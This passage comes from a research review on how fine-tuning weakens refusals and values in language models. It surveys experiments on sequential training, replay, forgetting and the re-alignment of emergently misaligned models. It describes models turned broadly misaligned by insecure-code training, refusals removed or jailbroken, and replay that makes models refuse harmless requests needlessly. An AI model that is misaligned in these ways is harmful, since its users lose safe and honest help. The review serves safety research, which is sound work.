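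Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, tried to establish the cause by intervening. They fine-tuned every weight of an aligned Llama-3.1-8B on a small sample of Alpaca and tracked how strongly each layer favoured words that open a refusal over words that open a compliant answer. The refusal signal still grew from layer to layer, but the compliance signal grew earlier and ended higher. They then copied activations from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one at the position where the answer begins. Copying the final layer's activations restored 96.9% of the aligned model's preference for refusing, and copying them from the fine-tuned model into the aligned one eliminated that preference.

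This evidence is weaker than the figure makes it look. After the final layer, the model only rescales the activation and converts it into a probability for each token, so copying that activation is almost the same as copying the aligned model's first word. It would restore the refusal no matter where in the network the damage began. Cao and colleagues found that the models with weakened refusals diverged from the others between 30% and 69% of the way through the layers, so the change probably starts well before the final layer.

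Guo and colleagues' recovery test is better evidence that the models could still recognise harm. Ten safety examples brought harmful compliance back to zero in both the Llama and the Qwen models fine-tuned on the small sample. Ten examples had similarly restored Llama-2's refusals in Zheng and colleagues' experiment.

### Why the first words matter

Both studies trace the damage to the start of the answer, where earlier work had given reason to expect it. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* compared aligned models with their base versions, token by token, on harmful answers. Their probabilities differed greatly for the first few tokens and much less for the rest. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96% of its responses to harmful requests. Starting the base model's answers with "I cannot" cut its rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 16.4%.

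Guo and colleagues ran a similar test on their fine-tuned Llama models. Starting the models' answers with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut harmful answers from 85.7% to 34.9% in one model and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another. They take this as a sign that the knowledge behind the refusals survived fine-tuning. But a base model with no safety training improves in much the same way, so the test can't show whether anything from safety training remained.

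Harmless data might disturb these openings because alignment also teaches the model to begin ordinary replies with stock phrases, such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" Many task datasets start directly with the answer. If the model gives the answer's first token a probability of 0.1%, its loss there is −ln(0.001), or 6.9, compared with 0.7 for a token with a probability of 50%. The first tokens therefore produce unusually large updates, which may also disturb how the model begins refusals.

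The timing fits this explanation. When the researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise conversations, harmful compliance rose from 1.5% to 22.1% in the first ten steps and reached only 25.5% after more than 600. The explanation fits the GSM8K results less well. GSM8K's answers also start without pleasantries, but training on them weakened refusals in only one of Cao and colleagues' models.

The researchers also tried a remedy that penalised changes to the first five tokens. On the summarising task, harmful compliance after training was 3.2% instead of 23.4%, and the summaries were almost as good. However, the method also began training with smaller steps, and a separate test showed that these accounted for nearly all of the reduction. Harmful compliance was 3.8% with the smaller initial steps alone and 23.1% with the penalty alone. When the training data were openly harmful, the smaller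 initial steps alone did not help, but the penalty helped a great deal. For ordinary data, large early updates therefore seem to be a bigger problem than leaving the first tokens unprotected.

### How far refusals fell

Cao and colleagues found weakened refusal in 84 models, but 61 of these still complied with fewer than half of the harmful requests. Fine-tuning eroded refusal in those 61 models but left them far from the opposite extreme. Cao and colleagues didn't measure harmful compliance in the base models, so we can't calculate a return fraction for their results.

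The figures in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* do let us calculate how far fine-tuning moved the aligned models back toward the baseline, because the researchers tested the base, aligned and fine-tuned models on the same harmful requests and used the same kind of judge. In the table, a fraction of 1 is a full return to the baseline.

| Model or training data | Llama-2-7B, harmful answers | Return fraction | Gemma-7B, harmful answers | Return fraction |
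|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.6% | – | 85.4% | – |
| Aligned model | 1.5% | – | 1.8% | – |
| Conversation summaries | 23.4% | 0.33 | 2.0% | 0.00 |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 0.21 | 2.8% | 0.01 |
| Mathematics problems | 3.3% | 0.03 | 2.9% | 0.01 |
| Openly harmful answers | 88.9% | 1.30 | 81.6% | 0.95 |

Fine-tuning on harmless data moved Llama-2 at most a third of the way back to its baseline and barely moved Gemma. Only Llama-2 passed its baseline, and only after fine-tuning on the harmful examples. Its score of 1.30 may overstate the effect, because a base model sometimes gives a useless answer where a chat model would give a harmful one.

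Guo and colleagues' results are the main exception to the usual partial loss of refusals. Full fine-tuning on the small Alpaca sample raised harmful compliance from 6% to 75% in the standard Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while with LoRA it was 2%. The full fine-tuning was unusually disruptive, since it also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by almost 14 points. But Qwen-2.5-7B lost fewer than five points on that test and its harmful compliance still rose from 7% to 64%, so a general loss of ability can't fully explain the increase.

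They also gave some copies extra safety training beforehand, which again tests Ji and colleagues' finding that more safety training led to a steeper fall. Copies with 256 extra safety examples started at 0% harmful compliance. After full fine-tuning on harmless data (Alpaca or Dolly), they ended 4 to 10 points less safe than the standard models in both model families. They can't have lost this extra safety by imitating harmful answers, because the fine-tuning data contained none. Copies with about 10,000 extra examples ended safer than the standard models in three of the four comparisons, so the damage did not simply grow with the amount of safety training. Still, each result averages only two random seeds, and in Cao and colleagues' study, changing only the seed moved harmful compliance by as much as 26 points.

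## Learning new tasks in sequence and losing earlier values

Developers often fine-tune the same model several times, perhaps to teach it programming and later a new language. Each round can further weaken refusals and erode values that have nothing to do with refusing. Experiments on repeated training show that how much the model loses depends heavily on choices that seem unrelated to safety, such as the order of tasks and the size of the training steps.

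### Three tasks in six orders

In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) used LoRA to teach aligned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B three harmless tasks: writing code, summarising German text and answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples, and they tried all six orders. After each task, they gave the model 240 harmful requests from HarmBench and had a classifier judge the answers. Before this training, Mistral complied with 52.1% of the requests and Llama with 5.8%.

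They ran every order with and without replay, which here meant adding 500 safety examples to each task's data. The table shows harmful compliance after the third task.

| Order of tasks | Mistral, no replay | Mistral, replay | Llama, no replay | Llama, replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, summaries, science | 76.2% | 6.2% | 43.3% | 0.8% |
| Summaries, code, science | 74.6% | 6.7% | 52.1% | 1.2% |
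| Code, science, summaries | 73.8% | 6.2% | 33.8% | 0.8% |
| Science, code, summaries | 62.5% | 8.8% | 27.9% | 0.8% |
| Summaries, science, code | 67.1% | 8.3% | 24.6% | 0.8% |
| Science, summaries, code | 57.9% | 8.3% | 19.6% | 2.1% |

Without replay, every order left both models less safe than they started, and the orders that ended with science questions were the worst. A task's effect on safety varied with the order of training. Code training raised Llama's harmful compliance by 24.6 points when it came first, but lowered it by 2.5 and 14.2 points in the two orders where it came last. Code training left Llama at 20–30% and Mistral at 58–67%, whatever came before it. Each kind of data may therefore move a model towards a particular level of harmful compliance, at least when the model has recently learned something else. Science questions didn't fit this pattern in Llama, where compliance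 after them ranged from 10% to 52%.

Most of these runs used a single random seed. When the researchers repeated one order with three seeds, the final scores had standard deviations of 1.3 points for Mistral and 2.5 for Llama, so the larger differences between orders are probably real.

If the same holds after a model's refusals are removed, later harmless training could make the model more or less compliant, depending on the task. General fine-tuning has partly reversed the deletion of a refusal direction, but nobody seems to have varied the order of training tasks after removing refusals.

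### Replay that preserves and replay that overshoots

The 500 replay examples consisted of 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests that looked harmful, with helpful answers. A model can learn from such examples by imitating the supplied answers or by matching the outputs that the original model gave on the same text. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado separated the two with the formula

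loss = task loss + β · (loss on supplied answers) + α · (squared distance from original outputs).

Setting α to zero leaves only imitation, and setting β to zero leaves only matching. The next table gives averages over three of the six orders. Over-refusal is measured on a difficult part of OR-Bench.

| Training | Mistral, harmful compliance | Mistral, over-refusal | Llama, harmful compliance | Llama, over-refusal |
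|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| No replay | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Imitation | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Matching | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Matching kept both models close to their original behaviour, including its faults. Imitation made Mistral refuse far more than it had before, and its needless refusals rose fivefold. If the goal was only to preserve the original model, this overshot towards caution. A more even mix of harmful and harmless replay examples cut Mistral's needless refusals by 11 to 15 points but raised harmful compliance by 1 to 6 points. The researchers tried this mix in only two task orders.

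Scores on the three tasks were similar with and without replay, so they would not have revealed the changes in safety. Tracking the refusal direction would also have been misleading. In Mistral, its cosine similarity to the original direction fell to 0.74 without replay and to 0.72 with imitation, although one model had become much less safe and the other much safer.

Imitation also explains why Mistral's cybersecurity refusals overshot when Mushtaq and colleagues fine-tuned the model with a retain set. Penalizing departures from the model's original outputs in the untargeted subjects should keep those refusals near their original level. This prediction is untested, but it fits what Soligo and colleagues found with a similar penalty.

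### Losing compassion towards animals

A model can also lose values that it doesn't express through refusals. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had learned compassion towards animals from 3,000 synthetic texts during mid-training, a stage between pretraining and alignment. They then trained copies on either general helpfulness data or programming problems, using supervised fine-tuning for some and reinforcement learning for others. A language model graded the copies' answers to 30 English questions from ANIMA, a test of moral reasoning about animals.

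| Later training | Compassion score |
|---|---|
| None | 60.2% |
| Supervised, programming | 65.2% |
| Supervised, helpfulness | 35.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, programming | 30.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, helpfulness | 15.4% |

In one question, a farmer said several hundred wild horses had overrun their land. The copy with supervised helpfulness training recommended culling and fencing, gave a price per head and did not mention the animals' welfare. The copy trained on programming also suggested culling, but discussed how to do it humanely and offered fertility control and relocation as alternatives.

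The 24.5-point drop after supervised helpfulness training is large, with a 95% interval of about 16 to 33 points. The small rise after programming training could easily be chance. Although all the later training was in English, the copy trained for helpfulness also scored 16 points lower than the starting model on questions in other languages.

Some of the drop may reflect a general loss of ability, as Seawell and colleagues acknowledge. The helpfulness copy scored 22% on the test's control questions, compared with 56% for the starting model. The comparison also leaves out Llama before its compassion training, so it has no baseline for calculating a return fraction.

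A second test measured moral reasoning under uncertainty, but its results are hard to trust. On its 67 English questions, the programming copy scored 25.5 points higher than the helpfulness copy in one run and only 2.8 points higher in another.

Seawell and colleagues suggest that helpfulness data interfere more because answering everyday questions draws on the same internal representations as ethical judgment, while programming mostly uses different ones, but they did not measure those representations. The difference is less clear for refusals. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, Dolly, the helpfulness dataset used here for supervised training, weakened refusals only slightly more often than programming instructions did.

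Training a model to comply resembles helpfulness training, so on this account it should erode compassion more than deleting the refusal direction. Nobody seems to have measured compassion towards animals before and after removing refusals in either way.

### Does reinforcement learning cause less forgetting?

The low scores after reinforcement learning are surprising, because two earlier studies found that it preserves old abilities better than supervised fine-tuning does. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own answers instead of someone else's text.

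Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, used reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning to train a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and using software tools. They tried dozens of settings for each method and compared the best trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping older abilities. As performance on the new task improved, the older abilities hardly changed with reinforcement learning but declined with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

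The researchers' explanation is that reinforcement learning leaves a model's output closer to where it began. They measured the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(original ‖ new) = Σ p_original(y) · ln[p_original(y) / p_new(y)],

where the sum covers every possible answer y. Suppose a question has two correct answers, and the original model gives the first 80% of the time and the second 20%. A reward for correctness accepts both, so it gives the model little reason to change the balance much. A supervised dataset might contain only the second answer. Moving to a 90:10 split produces a distance of 0.04, while moving to 10:90 produces 1.36, even though both new models are always right.

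This distance on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition network and 71% in the language models. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58% in the image network. Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out which set of correct labels lay closest to the image network's original output. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the training data seems to matter more than the method.

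Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) also concluded in *Retaining by Doing* that the advantage comes from training on a model's own answers. Two of their tests of older abilities measured safety. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B on general-knowledge questions, its average score on the other tests fell by 38.5 points with supervised fine-tuning and rose by 0.2 with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers also caused little forgetting if the model wrote new ones before each pass through the data. But the KL distance did not always predict forgetting in their experiments.

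### How much of the gap is tuning?

Researchers usually choose the training settings that score best on the new task. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) argue in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain: SFT Forgets Far Less than You Think* that this habit causes much of the forgetting. They repeated four comparisons from *Retaining by Doing*, then ran the supervised fine-tuning again with smaller training steps and fewer examples per step. Each cell in the table gives the change on the new task, then the average change on older abilities, in percentage points.

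| Model and new task | Supervised, earlier settings | Supervised, gentler settings | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | +9.3, −33.0 | +12.1, +0.6 | +12.0, −1.2 |
| Llama 8B, following instructions | +22.6, −25.9 | +18.2, −1.6 | +21.4, −2.0 |
| Llama 1B, general knowledge | +4.3, −24.0 | +6.2, −2.7 | +8.7, −0.1 |
| Llama 1B, following instructions | +26.3, −20.8 | +24.6, −3.9 | +21.6, −0.3 |

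Gentler settings prevented most of the forgetting in all four cases. With those settings, supervised fine-tuning preserved the larger model's old abilities about as well as reinforcement learning did, but the smaller model still lost less with reinforcement learning.

This is strong evidence that *Retaining by Doing* overstates the gap, but it bears less directly on *RL's Razor*. Shenfeld and colleagues had already compared the two methods over many settings, and Joshi and colleagues did not repeat those experiments. Smaller steps probably also keep a model's output closer to the original model's, so the explanation based on distance could still hold even if supervised fine-tuning is less harmful than it seemed.

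Average scores can also hide a loss of safety. Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B on law questions, using the settings with the best overall balance of new learning and retention. Its score on a test of refusing harmful prompts fell from 77.2% to 65.2%, and its score on a test of resisting jailbreaks fell from 21.5% to 10.7%. After training on science questions, scores on older abilities fell by only 1.4 points on average, but the jailbreak score fell by 3.6. Self-distillation, in which the model learns from its own answers under the guidance of a copy that has seen the correct answer, lowered the jailbreak score by 8.1 points on the same task.

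The reward may explain why compassion fared so badly under reinforcement learning. Shenfeld et al. and Chen et al. rewarded correct answers, which a model could give without changing its values. Seawell et al. used reward models trained on human preferences, which may favour answers that leave out concerns the user didn't raise. They also used different reward models for helpfulness and programming, so the gap between the two reinforcement-learning scores can't be attributed to the data alone.

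The distance account predicts that removing firm refusals should disturb other abilities much more than removing borderline ones, even with the best training method. If a model complies with a request with probability p, the nearest model that always complies is at a distance of −ln p, measured as KL(new ‖ original). This distance is 0.69 for a request that the model grants half the time, but 6.9 for one that it grants once in a thousand attempts. Distance in this direction predicted forgetting nearly as well in the image network, at 93%, but nobody seems to have tested the prediction on refusals.

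Joshi and colleagues' results suggest that gentler training would also reduce the side effects of removing refusals. The evidence is mixed, since smaller early steps protected Llama-2 when the training data were harmless but not when they were openly harmful.

### Skills that only seem lost

At the largest step size that Joshi and colleagues tried, scores fell by 20 to 49 points on tests that required a written answer, but by only 3 to 8 points on multiple-choice and similar tests. The models seem to have kept much of their knowledge but become worse at producing usable answers.

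Zheng and colleagues, who restored Llama-2's refusals with ten examples, call this "spurious forgetting". To demonstrate it, they trained a model from scratch on facts about 100,000 invented people, such as their birthdays and employers. The model learned to answer questions about these people, then began learning about 20,000 new ones. Within 150 steps of this new training, its accuracy on the first group fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

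To check whether the facts were still there, the researchers retrained the model on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. It answered almost all of the test questions correctly, though it could not have relearned those facts from the retraining data. Even after all the training on the new people, its accuracy recovered to 96%. The model had mostly lost the connection between a question and the stored fact.

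Some remedies kept that connection much better than others:

| Method | Accuracy on the original people |
|---|---|
| No protection | 11% |
| Penalty on changes to important weights | 13% |
| Freezing the lower layers | 44% |
| Replaying 20% of the old questions | 77% |
| Replaying 50% of the old questions | 81% |

Kirkpatrick and colleagues' 2016 weight penalty failed because it did not identify the lower layers as important. Freezing those layers worked better and also protected refusals. The short fine-tuning that had removed Llama-2's refusals raised harmful compliance to 99.8% without protection, but only to 1.2% with the bottom six layers frozen.

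*Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) links the effect to the first few tokens of an answer, where refusals are also fragile.

If brief fine-tuning hides refusals in the same way, retraining on refusals in some subjects should bring them back in others. Researchers could check this as in the test with invented people, by retraining on half of the subjects and testing the other half. They would also need to include harmless requests to detect a model that refuses everything. The ten-example recovery did not separate subjects this way. Seawell and colleagues suspect that their model's compassion was also suppressed rather than destroyed, but they did not try to restore it.

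### The examples that do the most damage

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* tests whether the examples that weaken safety most can be identified by the size of their gradients, which measures how strongly each example changes the model's weights during training. The researchers ranked 15,000 examples from Dolly by gradient size and trained aligned models on sets of 3,000 chosen in different ways. This table shows the models' compliance with harmful requests after training.

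| Examples used | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (aligned model) | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Middle-sized gradients | 5.8% | 4.9% |

Selecting training examples by gradient size also reduced harmful compliance over a sequence of four tasks. Averaged over the stages, harmful compliance in Qwen was 36.7% with ordinary training and 10.2% with training on examples with middle-sized gradients. In Llama, it was 44.2% and 18.3%. Training on the examples with the smallest gradients made the models safer still, but lowered their task scores by one or two points.

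Many of the large gradients came from examples with very short answers, where a chat model would have written more. This fits the idea that harmless data weaken refusals partly by changing how answers begin. The researchers prefer an explanation based on elasticity, the pull back towards pretrained behaviour. Training on these examples did leave the models' output closer to that of the pretrained versions, but the direction of the gradients had only a weak to moderate link with a return to the pretrained weights, and only in the final layer.

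They also argue that the size of the updates can't be the whole problem, because capping the gradients barely helped and left harmful compliance in Qwen at 31.2%. But their optimiser, AdamW, already rescales gradients according to their recent size, which can cancel much of the effect of a cap. So the experiment doesn't rule out large updates as the cause.

Gradient selection should be much less useful for removing refusals. If a model firmly refuses a request, a compliant answer is very unlike what it would have written, so that example will usually have a large gradient. A filter that discards examples with large gradients would remove many of the ones that teach the model to comply. If the training data also include ordinary tasks, filtering only those examples might still limit the damage, but this too is untested.

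## How quickly a misaligned model can be retrained

Later training can erode a model's values, but a short course of good data can seem to bring them back. After fine-tuning on insecure code made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, fine-tuning on about 120 good examples brought its test score almost back to normal. Whether that counts as a reversal depends on the standard. The easiest to meet is that test scores return to their earlier level. A stricter standard is that traits outside the main test return too. The strictest is that the retrained model resists a second round of bad training as well as the original resisted the first. Several experiments have restored test scores. The evidence on other traits is mixed, and no experiment has shown that a model's full resistance returns.

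### Recovery after 120 examples

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, after which about 15% of its answers to their 44 test questions were misaligned. They then trained it further on either secure code or correct health advice. After 35 steps, the rate was 0.1% with secure code and 0.5% with health advice. They report that the secure-code training took 120 examples. OpenAI's summary gives the same number of examples but 30 steps, which fits the batch size of four.

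The model may have become misaligned well before it had seen all 6,000 examples in the insecure-code dataset, so these numbers don't show that good behaviour is fifty times easier to teach than bad. The good answers also had an advantage because GPT-4o wrote them, so they were probably close to what the model would have said before the insecure-code training. Good answers from another source might retrain the model more slowly.

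The scores don't show whether the good data had to match the subject of the bad data. Wang and colleagues say the remaining 0.1% was a single ambiguous answer, which implies a test of roughly 1,000 answers. The 0.5% left after health advice would then be about five answers, and a difference of four could easily be chance.

By the end of retraining, the model retrained on secure code was less likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on health advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that good data from the same subject reverses more of the harmful training, while good data from another subject mainly stops its effects from spreading. A developer who retrained a model on health advice and tested it only on the general questions could therefore release a model that still wrote insecure code.

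### Traits outside the main test

Wang and colleagues also tested a broader set of bad behaviours. All of them became less common during retraining, but some were still above baseline after 180 steps, or about 720 examples. The "toxic persona" feature also remained above its original level after training on health advice. A raised feature doesn't prove that a model will misbehave, but the feature can rise even when no test answers are misaligned, as it did in a separate experiment with models trained on data containing only 5% bad examples.

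In the forum post *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment*, Tennant, Timm and colleagues tested whether a misaligned model regains simple factual accuracy after training on an unrelated subject, which papers on re-alignment mostly don't measure. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B on dangerous medical advice. The model then gave more wrong answers to easy factual questions, and in one case attributed *Romeo and Juliet* to Mickey Mouse. They then trained it on 1,600 questions and answers that were optimistic about the future of AI, repeating the set four times. Factual errors and misaligned answers both returned to about their original levels.

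The recovery in factual accuracy is more informative than the recovery on the misalignment questions, because several of those questions concerned AI or power, which are close to the subject of the optimistic answers. The optimistic answers would not obviously teach a model who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*. However, a commenter pointed out that the experiment had no comparison with neutral text. Any further training might have made the model forget the medical advice, whether or not the text was optimistic. The post also shows its results only as charts of single training runs, and the original Llama model already tended to make factual errors.

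*Conditional misalignment* tested whether a retrained model that rarely gave misaligned answers would give more of them if the prompt changed. The researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. After all 10,000, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard eight questions, and its score on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, was close to the original model's. They then asked the same eight questions with an instruction to format each answer as Python code. The rate of misaligned answers was 0.41%, about ten times higher than without the instruction, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

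The remaining effect is small. A rate of 0.41% is about ten of 2,400 answers (eight questions, each answered 100 times in each of three training runs). Training on good data afterwards also worked much better than mixing it with the bad data from the start. When insecure code made up only a fifth of a mixed dataset, the model still gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with the Python instruction. But the researchers already knew to try that instruction. A developer who didn't know what the bad data looked like would have little idea which prompts to test, and the standard questions would not reveal the problem.

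### Relearning from the same score

A model that has been misaligned and then retrained may be easier to misalign again, even if it passes every available test. Huang and colleagues looked for this effect by adding a third stage to their experiment. Once the reverse training had brought the models' scores back to the baseline, they trained the models towards the first behaviour again. The first stage had lasted between 128 and 1,024 steps, and models with a longer first stage relearned the behaviour faster. The pattern held for safe answers, misaligned advice, and positive and negative film reviews, averaged over three runs. The paper shows the speeds as curves and doesn't state how many times faster the relearning was.

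Matching the scores matters because a model with more earlier training might otherwise start the third stage ahead. For example, if one model still answered 60% of harmful requests safely and another 45%, the first would reach 90% sooner even if both learned at the same rate. Starting every model at the baseline score removes that advantage, although the matching was looser for misalignment, with a tolerance of three percentage points.

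The matching can't be perfect, because the measured rates are imprecise. With 1,000 test prompts, a safety rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and in the 44-prompt misalignment test, a single answer changed the score by 2.3 points. But these random errors should favour a short first stage as often as a long one, so they probably don't explain a pattern that appeared in every task.

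Huang and colleagues' formula shows how models with equal scores can learn at different speeds. In the simple case where an answer is one token, the term for the pull of the training data is

driving term = Σᵢ pᵢ(uᵢ − vᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of the training data made up of answer i, uᵢ is that answer's share of the model's safe answers, and vᵢ is its share of the unsafe ones.

Suppose two models both answer safely 40% of the time, and the training data always contain the same refusal. In the first model, which had little earlier safety training, that refusal might be one of five equally common safe answers, giving a driving term of 0.2. In the second, which had more, it might make up 60% of the safe answers, with four others at 10% each, giving a driving term of 0.6. If each model also has five equally common unsafe answers, the rebound terms are 0.04 and −0.04. The totals are 0.24 and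 0.56, so safety initially rises 2.3 times as fast in the second model. The reverse training made that model's safe answers less common overall, but when it does answer safely, it still strongly prefers one answer.

### What a cured model keeps

Because of faster relearning, a model that has lost its safety training should need only a little more of the same training to recover it. This fits the earlier result in which ten examples restored Llama-2's refusals. But a misaligned model that has just been retrained can also relapse quickly. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, training on good advice brought the misalignment score back to baseline, and then a few steps of training on bad advice fully restored the misalignment.

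As with the safe answers, Gemma-2-2B showed traces of the first stage at the matched scores, before the relapse. The table shows how much more probable each token of the bad advice typically was at those scores than before the first stage.

| Length of first stage | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 steps | 27% | 14% | 13% |
| 256 steps | 23% | 11% | 11% |
| 512 steps | 48% | 15% | 15% |
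| 1,024 steps | 21% | 19% | 20% |

The bad advice was more probable than before in every case, but the increase was only loosely correlated with the length of the first stage, and in the first run it didn't grow steadily. As with the film reviews, some of the increase probably came from the second stage, since good and bad advice are similar in form. The table is therefore better evidence that a trace remained than that the trace caused the faster relapse.

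Memorization of particular examples could also explain part of the speed. The first and third stages seem to have used the same 8,192 examples. At the batch size the paper describes, 128 steps would cover about a quarter of them, and 1,024 steps would cover all of them twice. A model with a long first stage would therefore have already trained on the answers it sees in the third. Using new examples in the third stage would show how much of the advantage remains without this repetition.

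Huang and colleagues cite earlier work by Hu and colleagues in which small amounts of loosely related, harmless text restored knowledge that models had been trained to lose. If misalignment behaves the same way, a retrained model might become misaligned again when trained on data that nobody would recognise as dangerous. This is untested, and recalling a fact may be quite different from returning to a bad disposition.

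A developer who has a copy of the model from before the bad training, or who can remove the LoRA matrices it added, can restore the earlier model instead of retraining. Retraining is mainly useful when no clean copy exists or when the later training also taught the model something worth keeping.

### Does retraining protect against a relapse?

Rao and colleagues found that about 40 examples of safe advice were enough to greatly reduce their model's misaligned answers. The greater length of the safe answers explained why the model then appeared immune to further training on risky advice.

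The effect of matching the lengths on the speed of recovery is less clear. According to the paper's abstract, rapid re-alignment largely disappeared. The results section reports more narrowly that the model still re-aligned soon after the change but could now be misaligned again. The detailed results therefore cast much more doubt on the model's resistance to a relapse than on the quick return of its test scores. Rao and colleagues report a similar pattern with medical advice, but they don't say whether the second misalignment took more or fewer examples than the first.

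A difference in answer length could also have affected the other experiments. Wang and colleagues don't report whether their good answers were as long as the insecure ones, so the figure of 120 examples might change if the lengths were equal. This is less of a problem for Huang and colleagues' main comparison, because all their models received the same kind of data in the third stage. The length of those answers can't by itself explain why models with a longer first stage learned from them faster.

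The best evidence that resistance might return comes from *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers put Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct through five rounds, each with training on unsafe answers followed by safety training. After each stage, they tested the model with 1,900 harmful questions and had three language models vote on whether each answer was safe. Over the rounds, the model gave gradually fewer unsafe answers after the unsafe training and more after the safety training. Its general abilities also declined modestly.

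This result could be compatible with faster relearning, even though a model that had seen the unsafe answers four times might be expected to adopt them more readily the fifth time. Zhang and colleagues measured where each round ended, while Huang and colleagues measured how fast the score changed from a matched start. A model's score could change quickly at first and still stop short of its earlier extreme. Repeated training in opposite directions may also damage a model so that it learns less from either dataset, which would fit the decline in its abilities. In that case, the smaller effect of the unsafe training would reflect general damage rather than recovered safety. The experiment used one model, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the scores would eventually level off.

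A more direct test would compare an original aligned model with a retrained one that has the same scores. Researchers would train both on the same bad examples and calculate

resistance ratio = bad examples needed after retraining / bad examples needed originally.

Suppose the original model needs 400 examples before 20% of its answers are misaligned, and the retrained model needs only 100. The ratio is 0.25, so the retrained model has a quarter of the original's resistance even though its score is normal. A ratio of 1 would meet the strictest standard. None of these studies reports such a ratio for a finished assistant. Huang and colleagues came closest, but they used base models that had received only brief instruction training. A finished assistant has had far more safety training, and traces of it might slow a relapse as well as speed a recovery.

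The same test would work for refusals. Rao and colleagues gave their models both harmful requests and harmless questions and found no strong sign of misalignment, so their cycles provide little evidence about how models lose or regain refusals. The recoveries with ten safety examples are more relevant, but they show only that refusal scores return. Removing the restored refusals again, with different training data, would show whether the model had also regained its resistance to losing them.

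## Why a narrow change spreads

A change to one behaviour can spread because the training data never show where it should stop, or because other behaviours depend on the same weights. The model may also be returning to its pretrained behaviour, or taking on a different character. Each explanation fits some of the experiments and conflicts with others. Domingues and colleagues point out that nobody can yet test the competing explanations of emergent misalignment against one another, because the evidence for each comes from different data, models and training methods.

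### A refusal score with three terms

A made-up example shows how one-sided data can remove refusals that nobody targeted. Suppose a model's tendency to refuse a request is

refusal score = bias + caution + danger.

The bias term applies to every request, the caution term to any request that sounds risky, and the danger term only to requests that are dangerous. They start at −1, 2 and 2. The model refuses with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where the score s is the sum of the terms that apply. A borderline request, which sounds risky but isn't dangerous, scores 1, so the model refuses it 73% of the time. A dangerous request scores 3, and the model refuses it 95% of the time.

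A developer then trains the model only on compliant answers to borderline requests. Bias and caution contribute equally to refusals of those requests, so training lowers both by the same amount, say 2. No training example involves danger, so the danger term does not change.

| Stage | Bias | Caution | Danger | Refusal rate, borderline | Refusal rate, dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −1 | 2 | 2 | 73% | 95% |
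| After compliant answers only | −3 | 0 | 2 | 5% | 27% |
| After compliant answers and warranted refusals | −3 | 0 | 6.2 | 5% | 96% |

Training only on compliant answers lowers both refusal rates by 68 points, a spillover ratio of 1.0, even though the data contains no dangerous requests. The model can still tell the two kinds of request apart, because danger adds 2 to the score as before, but that is no longer enough to make it refuse most dangerous requests.

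In the last row, the developer also includes one refusal of a dangerous request for every compliant answer. Each refusal pushes all three terms up, while each compliant answer pushes bias and caution down. Only a higher danger term fits both kinds of example. If the three terms learn at the same rate, refusals of dangerous requests dip to about 81% early in training, then recover to 96% by the time refusals of borderline requests have fallen to 5%.

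This remedy can still leave the model vulnerable to jailbreaks. Suppose a jailbreak disguises a dangerous request so that it no longer triggers the danger term. Before training, the model would still have refused it 73% of the time because of caution. After training with the warranted refusals in the data, it would refuse only 5% of the time. Goyal and Daumé found a milder version of this pattern when they steered Llama-3.1-8B, which kept nearly all its refusals of plain harmful requests but lost almost half its resistance to jailbreaks.

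The effect also depends on how firm the refusals were before fine-tuning. If the danger term had started at 6, training on compliant answers alone would have lowered the refusal rate for dangerous requests only from 99.9% to 95%.

Mushtaq and colleagues also tested their models on XSTest's harmless questions, which resemble the borderline requests here. The Qwen results fit the example well. Unlearning safety refusals cut Qwen's refusals of these questions from 51.5% to 10.5%, while unlearning cybersecurity refusals cut them only to 47%. The wider spillover therefore came with a much larger loss of general caution. The Mistral results fit less well, because safety unlearning cut its cybersecurity refusals by 57 points but its refusals of the XSTest questions only from 42% to 34.5%.

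### A lower limit on spillover

In the example, spillover happens because borderline and dangerous requests share two terms. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues prove in *Local Edits, Global Spillover* that this kind of sharing makes some spillover unavoidable under certain conditions.

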